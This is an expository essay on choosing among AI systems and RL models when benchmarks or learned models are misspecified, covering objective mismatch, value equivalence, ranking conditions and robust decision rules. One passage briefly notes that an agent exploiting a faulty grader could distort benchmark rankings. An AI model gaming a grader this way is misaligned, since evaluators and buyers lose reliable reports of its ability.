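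Other errors are harmless for one decision and serious for another. Suppose demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, but the shop's model fixes the standard deviation at 10. The median is still 50, so the order for the $1 product is right. For the $9 product, the model gives 63 when the best order is 76. The shop could not detect this error from years of good orders for the $1 product.

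### Accurate predictions, poor control

The same difficulty arises with a sequence of decisions as with a single stock order. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Some agents plan using a learned model of their environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Developers usually fit this model by maximum likelihood and hope that better predictions will lead to better plans.

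In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested this hope on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. They trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and compared each model's likelihood with the reward an agent earned by planning with it. When likelihood was measured on data from expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. On data that covered the whole range of states, there was no clear trend. A model can gain likelihood by predicting states that a competent agent never enters, without increasing the agent's reward.

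Lambert and colleagues also showed that reward can fall a long way with no loss of likelihood. They took a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions were similar to the original ones except around one moment, when a small difference in the model's predictions changed the outcome. They searched for such a model deliberately and measured its reward over five trials, so the result shows that such models exist but not that ordinary training often produces them.

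As a partial remedy, they gave more weight in training to data close to an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce. But when all the data came from very near that path, performance fell, because the agent sometimes strayed and the model couldn't help it get back. The method also requires knowing a good path in advance, which is usually what the agent is supposed to find.

Fitting by likelihood does have a theoretical justification. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 46 papers on the problem, trace it to a bound on how far a model can misjudge an agent's total reward. If the agent behaves as it did when the data were collected, the error is at most

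√2 × γR/(1 − γ)² × √ε,

where R is the largest possible reward per step, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and ε is the model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. An ε of zero guarantees a perfect assessment. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the total reward is at most 100, and to guarantee an error below 10 the divergence must be below about 0.0000005. A misspecified model may never come that close, however much data it has, and above that level the bound permits large errors without implying that they occur.

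There is still a case for fitting a model to the truth instead of the task. Wei and colleagues note that an agent with a model of its environment can plan for new goals, and this advantage shrinks if the model was built around one goal. The opposite risk, that a model fitted without regard to the task will serve it badly, is familiar to engineers who develop a system in parts. In a self-driving car, one team may build the module that forecasts how other vehicles will move and another the module that steers. According to the survey, each module can pass its own tests and the two can still fail together.

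### Models that are equivalent for planning

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for a wrong model to be as good as the true one for planning. Planning methods often work with a value function v, which assigns to each state an estimate of the reward still to come. They improve the estimate by repeating a step called the Bellman update. For an agent that follows a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, the new value of a state s is

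T[v](s) = E[r + γv(s′)],

the expected sum of the immediate reward r and the discounted value of the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they give the same result for every policy and every function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will reach the same plan with either model, even if one of them is badly wrong about everything else.

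Suppose an action leaves a robot at a random distance from its charger, uniform between 0 and 100 metres, but the robot's model is an exponential distribution fitted by maximum likelihood. If the loss is proportional to the distance, only the average distance matters. The model has the right average, 50 metres, so it is value equivalent to the truth for this loss. If the loss is the square of the distance, the true expected loss is 3,333, but the model gives 5,000. The robot would then wrongly choose an alternative with a certain loss of 4,000.

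An exponential distribution with a mean of 40.8 would give the correct expected loss of 3,333, so the family contains a value-equivalent model, but maximum likelihood does not select it. Grimm and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. Maximum likelihood selects the model that best matches the overall distribution of next states, regardless of which policies and value functions the planner will use. When no model in the family matches that distribution exactly, the selected model may lose accuracy that matters for planning in exchange for accuracy that doesn't.

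Each additional policy or value function can only shrink the set of equivalent models. If the robot has to plan for both kinds of loss, no exponential distribution works, because one loss requires a mean of 50 and the other a mean of 40.8. A full table of transition probabilities for an environment with 10 states and 2 actions has 180 free numbers. If the policies cover both actions, requiring the right updates for five independent value functions leaves at most 100 of those numbers undetermined. Requiring them for ten leaves none, so a model that serves every decision must be the true one.

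Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models and fitted them either by maximum likelihood or by matching Bellman updates. On two small tasks, navigating four rooms and catching a falling object, agents did better with the models fitted to Bellman updates in every comparison, and the advantage was greatest when capacity was most limited. The method also did better at balancing a pole with neural network models. Grimm and colleagues suggest that the same principle explains the success of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose model learns to predict the quantities its planner uses, not the full state of the game. By the time of Wei and colleagues' survey, value equivalence was the most common approach to objective mismatch.

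By the same theory, a model can sometimes serve a new decision without modification. If it gives the right updates for two value functions, it also gives the right updates for every weighted sum of them, because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations. A robot whose model correctly predicts the average distance and the average squared distance can therefore plan for any loss that is a weighted sum of distance and squared distance.

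The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks. If a benchmark publishes separate success rates for easy and hard tasks, instead of only a weighted average, any buyer who knows their mix of easy and hard tasks can calculate which system is best for it. A buyer with a third kind of task, such as questions in a language the benchmark leaves out, cannot do this, because the success rate on those tasks need not be any weighted sum of the other two.

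## When does a wrong model still rank the candidates correctly?

A buyer who sees only overall benchmark scores cannot recalculate them for a different mix of tasks, but the ranking may still be right. Let t be a candidate's true score, meaning its success rate on the target, and let m be its score under the model, such as a benchmark score. The error is e = m − t. For two candidates i and j,

m_i − m_j = (t_i − t_j) + (e_i − e_j).

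The better candidate therefore gets the higher model score unless the other candidate's error is larger by at least the true margin between them. A's benchmark score is too high by 0.325 and B's by 0.175. The difference of 0.15 exceeds B's true margin of 0.11, so A leads on the benchmark by 0.04. Any one of four conditions rules out such a reversal.

### The same error for every candidate

If all candidates have the same error, e_i − e_j is zero and m_i − m_j equals t_i − t_j. The ranking is right, and so are the gaps between candidates. For example, a strict time limit might lower every system's score by 5 points.

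An error is rarely the same across the whole scale. If a benchmark adds 0.2 to every score but caps scores at 1, two systems with true scores of 0.85 and 0.95 both get 1 and appear tied. The error may also depend on the candidate. For example, an LLM judge (a language model that grades other systems' answers) may favour some systems over others.

Unequal errors can even make a ranking more reliable. Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025), in *The Amenability Framework*, study how firms rank customers by how much an advertisement would influence them. They prove that bias affects the expected accuracy of a ranking only through the difference in bias within each pair. If the better candidate also has the larger upward bias, the gap widens and chance is less likely to reverse the order. The benchmark widens B's lead over C from 0.115 to 0.14. With 100 random tasks for each system, C would beat B about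 5% of the time on tasks from real use, but only about 1% on benchmark tasks.

### A score that rises with the true score

Suppose a candidate's measured score m is g(t), where t is its true score and g is the same strictly increasing function for every candidate. Then t_i > t_j implies g(t_i) > g(t_j), so the ranking is right even if the errors differ between candidates. For example, a grader that accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in ten turns a true score of t into 0.1 + 0.9t. Systems with true scores of 0.50 and 0.60 get 0.55 and 0.64.

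Fernández-Loría and Loría use a similar condition to explain why firms that want to reach the people an advertisement will persuade can often target them by predicted purchases. They call a person's tendency to be influenced "amenability". If everything that predicts purchases does so only through amenability, and purchases rise with amenability, then ranking people by predicted purchases also ranks them by the advertisement's effect.

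The condition fails for people who would buy anyway. Suppose an advertisement doubles everyone's odds of buying. It raises a 1% chance of buying by 1 percentage point, a 10% chance by 8 points and a 90% chance by only 5. Ranking customers by their predicted chance of buying then also ranks them by the advertisement's effect if all their chances are below about 41%, where the effect is greatest. This is often good enough for advertisers, since even the most likely buyers of many products have only a small chance of buying.

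Averaging over tasks can also break the condition, even if it holds on each task. A system that solves a problem with probability p on one try solves it at least once in k independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which increases with p. Now suppose a test has two problems. One system always solves the first and never the second, so it averages 50% however many tries it gets. Another solves each problem 30% of the time, so it averages 30% with one try and 97% with ten. A benchmark that allows one try ranks the two systems in the wrong order for a user who can check ten answers and keep a correct one.

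Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found this pattern after training Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. With one try per problem on the Omni-MATH test, the trained version solved 25.1% and the original solved 10.2%. With 256 tries, they solved 68.3% and 69.1%. That reversal is within the usual variation between training runs, but the trained version's 15-point lead had disappeared. On MATH500, an easier test, the trained version stayed ahead by 1 point.

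Zhou's explanation is that training can eliminate rare correct solutions. The system tries each problem eight times and learns from the attempts that succeed. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, leaving no success to learn from. Training on other problems may then make the correct solution even rarer.

### Better at every kind of task

If one candidate has a higher success rate on every kind of task, it has a higher average under any mix of them, because a weighted average of positive differences is positive. B beats C by 0.15 on easy tasks and 0.10 on hard ones, so its average lead is always between those two numbers. No other pair among the four systems meets this condition.

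The guarantee depends on how finely the evaluator divides the tasks. Suppose half of the benchmark's hard tasks are coding and half are law. B succeeds on 80% of the coding tasks and 20% of the legal ones, while C succeeds on 40% of both. Their averages on hard tasks are still 50% and 40%. But if the firm's hard tasks are all legal, C succeeds on 49% of all its tasks and B on 39.5%.

Sometimes no candidate is best at everything. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) compares methods of allocating computing resources under different patterns of demand, and reports that none ranked first for every pattern. One method, HPA, had the fewest violations of service targets when demand was constant or periodic, but ranked fifth when demand came in bursts.

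### A margin more than twice the largest error

Suppose the model's score for each candidate is within ε of the true score. At worst, the model scores the better candidate ε too low and the other ε too high, which reduces the lead by 2ε. The model therefore ranks the two correctly if their true scores differ by more than 2ε, but may not if they differ by less. For example, if ε is 0.05, systems with true scores of 0.60 and 0.52 could receive scores of 0.55 and 0.57.

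This condition depends only on the maximum size of the errors, not their pattern, so it is strict. The largest error among the four systems is 0.325, so the condition requires a margin above 0.65. The largest margin is 0.115, so none of the six pairs meets the condition, although the benchmark orders three of them correctly.

If the model reverses a pair, the margin between the two is at most 2ε, so the wrong choice loses at most that much. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* applies both points to an agent that chooses between two actions by their estimated values. If the error is less than half the gap between the true values, the agent picks the right action, and greater accuracy doesn't change its choice. When the gap is tiny, picking the wrong action loses little value. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses the same limit of twice the error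 for agents that estimate values with neural networks.

An agent that faces many situations makes mistakes only where the gap is at most 2ε, and each mistake loses at most 2ε. If small gaps are rare, the total loss shrinks faster than the error. In Farahmand's simulation of an agent moving along a chain of 500 positions, the error in the estimated values fell by about 5% with each round of calculation, while the loss fell by about 9%.

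### How far the difficulty mix can change

A more precise guarantee is possible when the benchmark differs from the target only in its mix of task difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place every task on a difficulty scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). Let Δ(z) be the difference between two systems' success rates on tasks of difficulty z. Their theorem assumes that this difference changes at a rate of at most L, so that |Δ(z) − Δ(y)| ≤ L|z − y| for all difficulties z and y.

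The theorem measures the difference between the two mixes by the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the least work needed to turn one mix into the other by moving tasks along the difficulty scale, where work is the share of tasks moved times the distance they move. The benchmark has 80% easy tasks and real use has 30%, so half of all tasks have to move from easy to hard. If easy tasks are at 0 and hard tasks at 1, W is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

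The proof follows the earth. Moving a share p of the tasks from difficulty z to difficulty y changes the overall difference between the systems by p(Δ(y) − Δ(z)), which is at most pL|y − z| in size. This is L times the work of the move. Adding up the moves in the cheapest plan gives

|benchmark difference − target difference| ≤ L × W.

If the margin on the target is greater than L × W, the change of mix is too small to reverse the order.

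A leads B by 0.10 on easy tasks and trails by 0.20 on hard ones, so L is 0.30. The bound is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, which exceeds the margin of 0.11, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their order. B overtakes A when the share of easy tasks falls below two-thirds. For B and C, L is 0.05 and the bound is 0.025, well below the margin of 0.115. Putting hard tasks at 0.5 on the scale instead of 1 would halve W and double L, leaving both bounds unchanged.

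| Pair, benchmark leader first | L | L × W | Lead on the benchmark | Lead in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| A and C | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| A and D | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.22 | −0.105 |
| B and C | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.14 | 0.115 |
| B and D | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| C and D | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

The inequality works in both directions, so a benchmark lead greater than L × W also guarantees that the benchmark ranks the pair correctly. Here the lead is large enough for A and C, B and C, and B and D, which are all the pairs the benchmark ranks correctly. The test is this accurate because there are only two levels of difficulty and every benchmark leader does relatively better on easy tasks. With more levels, the bound may be much larger than the actual change.

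The theorem can fail to apply for two reasons. First, if one system solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it, while the other declines gradually, the difference between their success rates jumps at that difficulty and no finite L exists. Second, the theorem assumes that a system's success depends only on difficulty. If a firm asks legal questions and the benchmark consists of equally difficult coding problems, W is zero but the systems' ranking may still change.

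A real evaluation also has sampling error. For a benchmark of n tasks with k attempts at each, Sun and colleagues add √(2 ln(2/δ)/(nk)) to the bound, which then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 500 tasks, one attempt at each and δ = 0.05, this adds 0.12. The bound for B and C rises to about 0.15 and no longer guarantees their order. With 32 attempts at each task, the term adds only 0.02, and the bound guarantees their order again.

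### Why a choice needs less than an estimate

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, consider a firm that sends a customer an offer only if it would raise their chance of buying by at least 1 percentage point. The firm needs to know only whether the effect on each customer reaches that threshold, not its exact size. If the true effect is 3 points, an estimate of 9 leads to the right decision and an estimate of 0.5 to the wrong one, although 0.5 is closer to the truth.

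A biased estimate may therefore be better than an unbiased one. Suppose the firm can estimate the 3-point effect from a small experiment. This estimate is unbiased but has a standard deviation of 2 points, so 16% of the time it falls below the threshold and leads to the wrong decision. The firm can also estimate the effect from its plentiful sales records. That estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, but it is biased because the firm advertised mostly to likely buyers.

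| Bias in the sales records | Average estimate | Chance of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points too low | 0.5 | 84% |
| 1.5 points too low | 1.5 | 16% |
| 1 point too high | 4 | almost zero |

The size of the bias matters less than whether it moves the average estimate across the threshold. A bias of −1.5 points doesn't, so more records would make the decision almost certain to be right, even though the estimate would never approach 3. A bias of −2.5 points does, so more records would make the decision almost certain to be wrong.

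Fernández-Loría and Provost also tested the idea on data from Criteo, an advertising platform that had chosen at random which of nearly 14 million users saw an advertisement. They trained one decision tree to estimate the advertisement's effect and another to predict conversions, such as purchases, among users who had not seen it. Targeting users by predicted conversions produced at least as many conversions as targeting them by estimated effect, whatever share of users they targeted. The conversion tree had far less training data, since only 15% of users had not seen the advertisement.

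A clearer measure of a related quantity can also rank candidates better than a noisy estimate of the right one. Fernández-Loría and Loría compare the two in a simplified calculation. Suppose both have noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the related quantity with a standard deviation of 2. The direct estimate then has a correlation of only 0.45 with the true effects. The measure of the related quantity does better if that quantity has a correlation above 0.5 with the true effects. A buyer faces this choice when deciding whether to rank AI systems by a short trial in real use or by a large benchmark.

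As test tasks are added, chance errors also stop affecting the ranking sooner than they stop affecting the scores. *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits* (2015) describes this as the key observation behind methods that rank designs by simulation. Suppose two systems succeed on 60% and 50% of tasks. With 100 random tasks each, the worse system scores higher about 8% of the time. With 400 tasks each, that happens about 0.2% of the time, while the typical error in each score only halves.

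### Stable ranks and unstable scores

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) argues that AI evaluation should rely on ranks because they are more stable than scores. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps. Its results depend partly on its scaffold, the software around the language model that manages its tools, memory and repeated attempts. Ndzomga used results from eight agent benchmarks with 33 scaffolds to test whether results on some of a benchmark's tasks could predict results on the full benchmark.

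The tests divided the agents in five ways, for example by separating newer agents from older ones to predict the newer agents' scores, or by leaving out all agents with a given scaffold. With the best method of selecting tasks for each benchmark, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. The accuracy of the predicted scores, which Ndzomga measured by R², varied much more. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. R² was 0.90 in the easiest test, 0.65 for unfamiliar scaffolds and 0.54 when a random fifth of the agents was left out. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, R² was negative for unfamiliar scaffolds while the rank correlation remained above 0.90.

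These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best selection method for each benchmark. Averaged over all methods, the rank correlations were between 0.85 and 0.91. Ndzomga's recommended method keeps only tasks with past success rates between 30% and 70%, since tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails provide little information about how the agents rank. It removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, with rank correlations from about 0.90 to 0.99. On SciCode, only four of 65 tasks had success rates between 30% and 70%, and the correlation was 0.74.

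Ndzomga also argues that full benchmark scores are poor measures of ability, because the tasks are not a representative sample, graders make mistakes and scaffolds affect the results. These faults affect ranks less, because the order stays the same if every agent's score changes from t to a + bt, with the same a and the same positive b. But if only one agent exploits a faulty grader, its score rises relative to the others, which can change the ranking. The experiments don't test for this, because they compare the shorter benchmarks with the full ones and not with real use.

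Some uses also require more than correct ranks. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) found that the order of test items by difficulty hardly changed when any one AI system was left out of the calculation, but cautions that predicted success rates depend on the numerical gap between a system's ability and an item's difficulty. Similarly, a buyer deciding whether B is worth a higher price than C needs to know how much better B is.

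### Can a buyer check the conditions?

The main objection to all these conditions is that they depend on the true scores, which the model is meant to estimate. Anyone who knew how far each candidate's model score was from its true score could subtract the error and would not need the conditions. The same problem arises when a firm compares an estimate with a threshold, because it must know something about the true effect to tell whether a biased estimate is on the right side of the threshold.

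The theorem of Sun and colleagues gives a partial answer, because a buyer can use it without knowing any true score. The lead on the benchmark is public, and the benchmark's results by difficulty give an estimate of L. To estimate W, the buyer has to record how difficult the firm's tasks are, but doesn't have to run any candidate on them. For A and B, the lead is 0.04 and L is 0.30, so their order is safe if W is below 0.13. A firm can therefore rely on that order if between 67% and 93% of its tasks are easy.

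If the buyer doesn't know the target's mix of easy and hard tasks, Sun and colleagues suggest assuming an even spread of difficulty, as they do in their survey of 25 benchmarks. Suppose two systems differ by 5 points on average across the difficulty scale, but nobody knows at which difficulties. An even spread will always give a difference of 5 points, while any other mix could give less. The even spread is therefore a neutral default, but it may not match a particular firm's tasks. In the example, assuming equal shares of easy and hard tasks would favour B, which is the right choice for the buyer with 30% easy tasks but the wrong one for a firm with 90%.

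The buyer still has to assume that each system does as well on the firm's tasks as on benchmark tasks of the same difficulty. Only a trial on the firm's own tasks can test this, but the trial can be fairly small if it only has to choose between two systems. Fernández-Loría and Provost make a similar point about advertising experiments, which usually need much less data to evaluate a way of choosing customers than to estimate the advertising's effect on each kind of customer. If the buyer gives A and B 200 random real tasks each, A will come out ahead only about 1% of the time. Telling B from D with similar confidence would take tens of thousands of tasks, but choosing the wrong one would cause only one extra failure in every 200 tasks.

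## What should one choose when the model may be wrong?

A buyer who has not run a trial or recorded how difficult the firm's tasks are cannot tell whether the benchmark ranks A and B correctly, but may still have to choose one. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. In Manski's notation, S is the set of states the buyer thinks possible, and w(c, s) is how well candidate c does in state s. Here a state is the share of tasks that are easy, and w(c, s) is the candidate's success rate at that share.

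Nearly everyone agrees that one should never choose a candidate if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. This rules out C, because B is better at both easy and hard tasks. Among the remaining candidates, Manski sees "no clearly best way to choose", and the proposed rules give different answers.

### The worst score and the largest regret

Wald's rule, maximin, picks the candidate whose worst result is best. It chooses c to maximise

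min over s in S of w(c, s).

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if following the rule, maximising the lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, compares each candidate with the best one available in the same state. It chooses c to minimise

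max over s in S of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)],

where d ranges over all the candidates on offer.

Suppose the buyer thinks any share of easy tasks is possible. The best available score at each share is the highest of four straight lines, so a candidate's regret is always largest when the tasks are either all easy or all hard.

| Candidate | Worst score | Regret if all tasks are easy | Regret if all tasks are hard | Largest regret |
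|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

Maximin picks D and minimax regret picks B, while A ranks first on the benchmark. At the true share of 30%, B is the best choice and D is only 0.005 behind, so both rules lead to a much better choice than the benchmark does. But D is riskier than this small gap suggests. In a firm where 90% of tasks are easy, its regret would be 0.285, against 0.07 for B.

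### Staying near the benchmark

A buyer may think that the benchmark's mix is wrong but not wildly wrong. Distributionally robust choice is maximin over all distributions within a stated distance of a reference distribution. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence D as the distance, the benchmark's mix q as the reference and a radius r, the rule chooses c to maximise

min over p with D(p‖q) ≤ r of E_p[w(c)],

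where E_p[w(c)] is the candidate's average score under the mix p.

A, B and C do worse as the share of easy tasks falls, so their worst case is the lowest share within the radius. A and B tie when two-thirds of tasks are easy, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.049. The rule picks A below that radius, B above it, and D once the radius reaches about 0.615, where the lowest share is 29%.

The usual guarantees for this rule require the true distribution to lie within the radius, as *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) states. The true share of 30% is at a distance of 0.583, so a buyer would need at least that radius to include it, and would then choose B. But a buyer using a radius of 0.1, which covers shares from about 60% to 95%, would also choose B. An ambiguity set can therefore lead to the right choice without containing the true distribution, if it extends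 far enough in the right direction.

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that if a set based on the Wasserstein distance has radius ε and contains the true distribution, the regret is at most 2Lε. Here L limits how fast a candidate's loss changes as conditions change. The chosen candidate's true result is no worse than its worst case, which is no worse than the worst case of the truly best candidate. The best candidate's worst case is at most 2Lε worse than its true result, because no two distributions in the set are more than 2ε apart. For the four systems, with ε = 0.5 and L = 0.65, the bound is 0.65. This doesn't help the buyer, because the regret can't exceed 0.35 for any mix.

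The buyer can also apply minimax regret to a limited set. *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026), a paper on where to place capacity before demand is known, notes that maximin and minimax regret can use the same ambiguity set and differ only in what they measure over it. With a radius of 0.1, A's largest regret is about 0.02 and B's is about 0.09, so minimax regret picks A, while maximin picks B. Minimax regret switches to B only at a radius of about 0.51. At small radii, the set contains more mixes where A has a large lead than where it trails.

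The choice of distance also determines which errors the buyer guards against. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if p includes a kind of task that q leaves out, so a buyer who uses it with a benchmark of coding problems never considers a legal question, however large the radius. A Wasserstein ball can include tasks of a difficulty absent from the benchmark, but it requires a scale on which to place them and an assumption about how the candidates would perform on them.

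### A price instead of a limit

A fixed radius treats a mix just inside it as fully possible and one just outside it as impossible. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent instead allow every distribution p but charge for its distance from the reference q. They value a candidate with utility u at

V = min over p of {E_p[u] + λD(p‖q)}.

A small λ makes distant distributions cheap, so it expresses a strong fear that the model is wrong. The p that achieves the minimum multiplies the weight of each state under q by exp(−u/λ) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This moves weight towards the tasks on which the candidate does badly. Substituting it into the formula gives

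V = −λ log E_q[exp(−u/λ)],

which requires only an average under the reference model.

With the 80% mix as the reference and λ = 0.2, A's worst mix has only 13% easy tasks. Adding the penalty of 0.21 to its average score of 0.39 on that mix gives a value of about 0.59. B's scores are more even, so its worst mix has 41% easy tasks, and its value is 0.64 + 0.07, or about 0.72 (both totals differ from the sums shown by 0.01 because of rounding). B therefore ranks above A despite its lower benchmark score. Of the four systems, the rule picks B for any λ between about 0.06 and 0.72, A for larger λ, and D for smaller λ.

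Guarding against a wrong mix counts against uneven performance, and another measure of distance makes this easier to see. If the penalty for distance is λ times half the average squared value of p/q − 1, the value becomes the average score minus its variance divided by 2λ, provided that no score exceeds the average by more than λ. Under the 80% mix, the variance between easy and hard tasks is 0.068 for A and 0.020 for B. With λ = 0.2, A falls from 0.82 to 0.65 and B from 0.78 to 0.73.

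### Several models, each possibly wrong

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues extend this rule to a decision-maker who has a list Q of models and suspects that none of them is correct. They call these models "structured", because each has some scientific or practical motivation. The other distributions are there only to guard against errors. The charge depends on the distance from p to the nearest model on the list:

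V = min over p of {E_p[u] + min over q in Q of c(p, q)},

where c(p, q) is a measure of distance. If c is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, V is the lowest of the values that Hansen and Sargent's formula gives for the models on the list.

If the planning tool allows only shares of easy tasks from 70% to 90%, ordinary maximin over that range picks A, as a plug-in decision does. The extended rule picks B, even though the range includes nothing close to the true share of 30%.

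| Measure | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, 80% easy | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.60 | A |
| Hansen–Sargent value around 80%, λ = 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 | B |
| Worst score from 70% to 90% easy | 0.755 | 0.745 | 0.61 | 0.60 | A |
| Extended value around 70% to 90%, λ = 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.60 | B |

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive the rule from axioms about two rankings. The first contains only the comparisons the decision-maker is sure of, and may leave some pairs unranked. It places option A at least as high as option B if A's value is at least as high as B's around every model on the list. The second ranking governs actual choices, so it must cover every pair. A consistency axiom requires choices to follow the first ranking wherever it applies. A caution axiom requires the decision-maker to take a guaranteed result over an uncertain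 option unless the first ranking places the uncertain option at least as high.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call a decision-maker neutral towards misspecification if they follow the listed models whenever all of those models agree. They prove that, within their framework, such a person must use ordinary maximin over the list. A buyer who applies maximin to shares from 70% to 90% is therefore cautious about which of those models is right, but makes no allowance for all of them being wrong.

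Protecting against misspecification also means giving up the familiar principle that mixing each of two options with the same guaranteed result never changes their order. Maximin satisfies this principle, but Hansen and Sargent's rule can violate it. Suppose the buyer has λ = 0.2 and prefers B to A, but then learns that the new system will handle only a quarter of the tasks, while staff handle the rest with a known success rate. The smaller stakes change the ranking just as raising λ to 0.8 would, and the buyer now prefers A. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that anyone whose sure ranking rules out such reversals will choose by maximin over the listed models. A firm that sets λ for one purchase therefore has to consider the stakes before reusing it for a larger one.

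The choice also depends on what the buyer doubts. The calculations for A and B treat the success rates on easy and hard tasks as exact and question only the mix. Suppose the buyer instead applies the penalty to the outcome of a single task, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The value of a system with benchmark score m is then −λ log[1 − m(1 − exp(−1/λ))]. This increases with m, so A comes first whatever λ is. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove more generally that, for a large class of distances, if every listed model makes one event at least as likely as another, the decision-maker will be at least as willing to bet on the first. Choosing a system for one task is a bet on its success, so general distrust of the benchmark does not change the choice. To affect the choice, the doubt has to be about a specific part of the benchmark, such as the mix of easy and hard tasks.

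If the charge stays the same, adding a model to the list can lower a candidate's value but never raise it, because the minimum is then taken over one more model. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues note that this may be too pessimistic, because a longer list could also make the decision-maker less afraid that all the models are wrong, which would justify a higher λ.

Without the axiom of caution, the decision-maker can average the values around the different models instead of taking the lowest. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues interpret each model's weight in this average as the probability that the model is the closest to the truth, which makes the weight a belief about the pseudo-true value. It cannot be the probability that the model is correct, because the decision-maker doubts that any of the models is.

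### Designing a benchmark for an unknown target

The designer of a public benchmark faces a similar problem, because the buyers who use it have different tasks. Sun and colleagues use a maximin argument to justify their default, an even spread of difficulty. They assume that one system's average lead over another across the difficulty scale is known, but that the lead at each difficulty could be anything from −1 to 1. The designer chooses the spread of tasks that makes the measured lead as large as possible in the worst case.

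Suppose the better system's average lead across the difficulty scale is 0.05, and 80% of the benchmark's tasks are in the easier half of the scale. In the worst case, the better system always succeeds and its rival always fails in the harder half and a small part of the easier half, and the reverse is true everywhere else. The better system then wins on 52.5% of the scale and loses on 47.5%, which gives the average lead of 0.05. But the part where it wins contains only 24% of the benchmark's tasks, so it scores 52 percentage points below its rival on the benchmark.

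The proof generalises this example to any uneven benchmark. The least-covered 52.5% of the scale contains less than 52.5% of the tasks, so the measured lead can fall below 0.05. Only an even spread of tasks preserves the average lead in the worst case.

This conclusion follows partly from how the problem is set up. The known average weights every part of the scale equally, which already makes an even spread the standard. If the designer instead knew the average lead over some other smooth spread of difficulty, the same argument would favour that spread. The result also depends on the scale, since stretching one part of it changes which benchmarks count as evenly spread.

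Sun and colleagues also measured how far the 25 benchmarks in their survey are from an even spread. The Wasserstein distances range from 0.036 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests reproducing published research, to 0.178 for ScienceQA, which asks school science questions. Ten of the 25 distances are 0.10 or more. If the relative performance of two systems changes with difficulty as much as that of A and B, a distance of 0.178 could change the measured lead by up to about 5 points.

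In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose Harmony, a measure of whether a benchmark's overall score represents its parts. For each AI system, they group questions for which the system gives similar probabilities to the possible answers, then calculate its accuracy in each group. They weight each group in proportion to its share of the questions times exp(−(d/b)²), where d is the difference between the group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and b reflects the typical spread among the groups. Harmony is the entropy of these weights, scaled from 0 to 1. It is high when many groups have substantial weight, and low when a few groups dominate because they are large or have accuracy near the overall accuracy.

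With easy and hard tasks as the two groups, the 80% mix gives A, B and C the same Harmony, 0.39, and gives D 0.72. A's scores on the two groups differ by 65 points and C's by only 30, but b grows with the gap and cancels the difference. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, all four systems get the maximum of 1. That benchmark would rank them B, A, D, C, which still puts A above D, although D does better than A in real use. Harmony thus measures how well an average represents the benchmark's own contents, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues distinguish from robustness to a change of conditions outside the benchmark.

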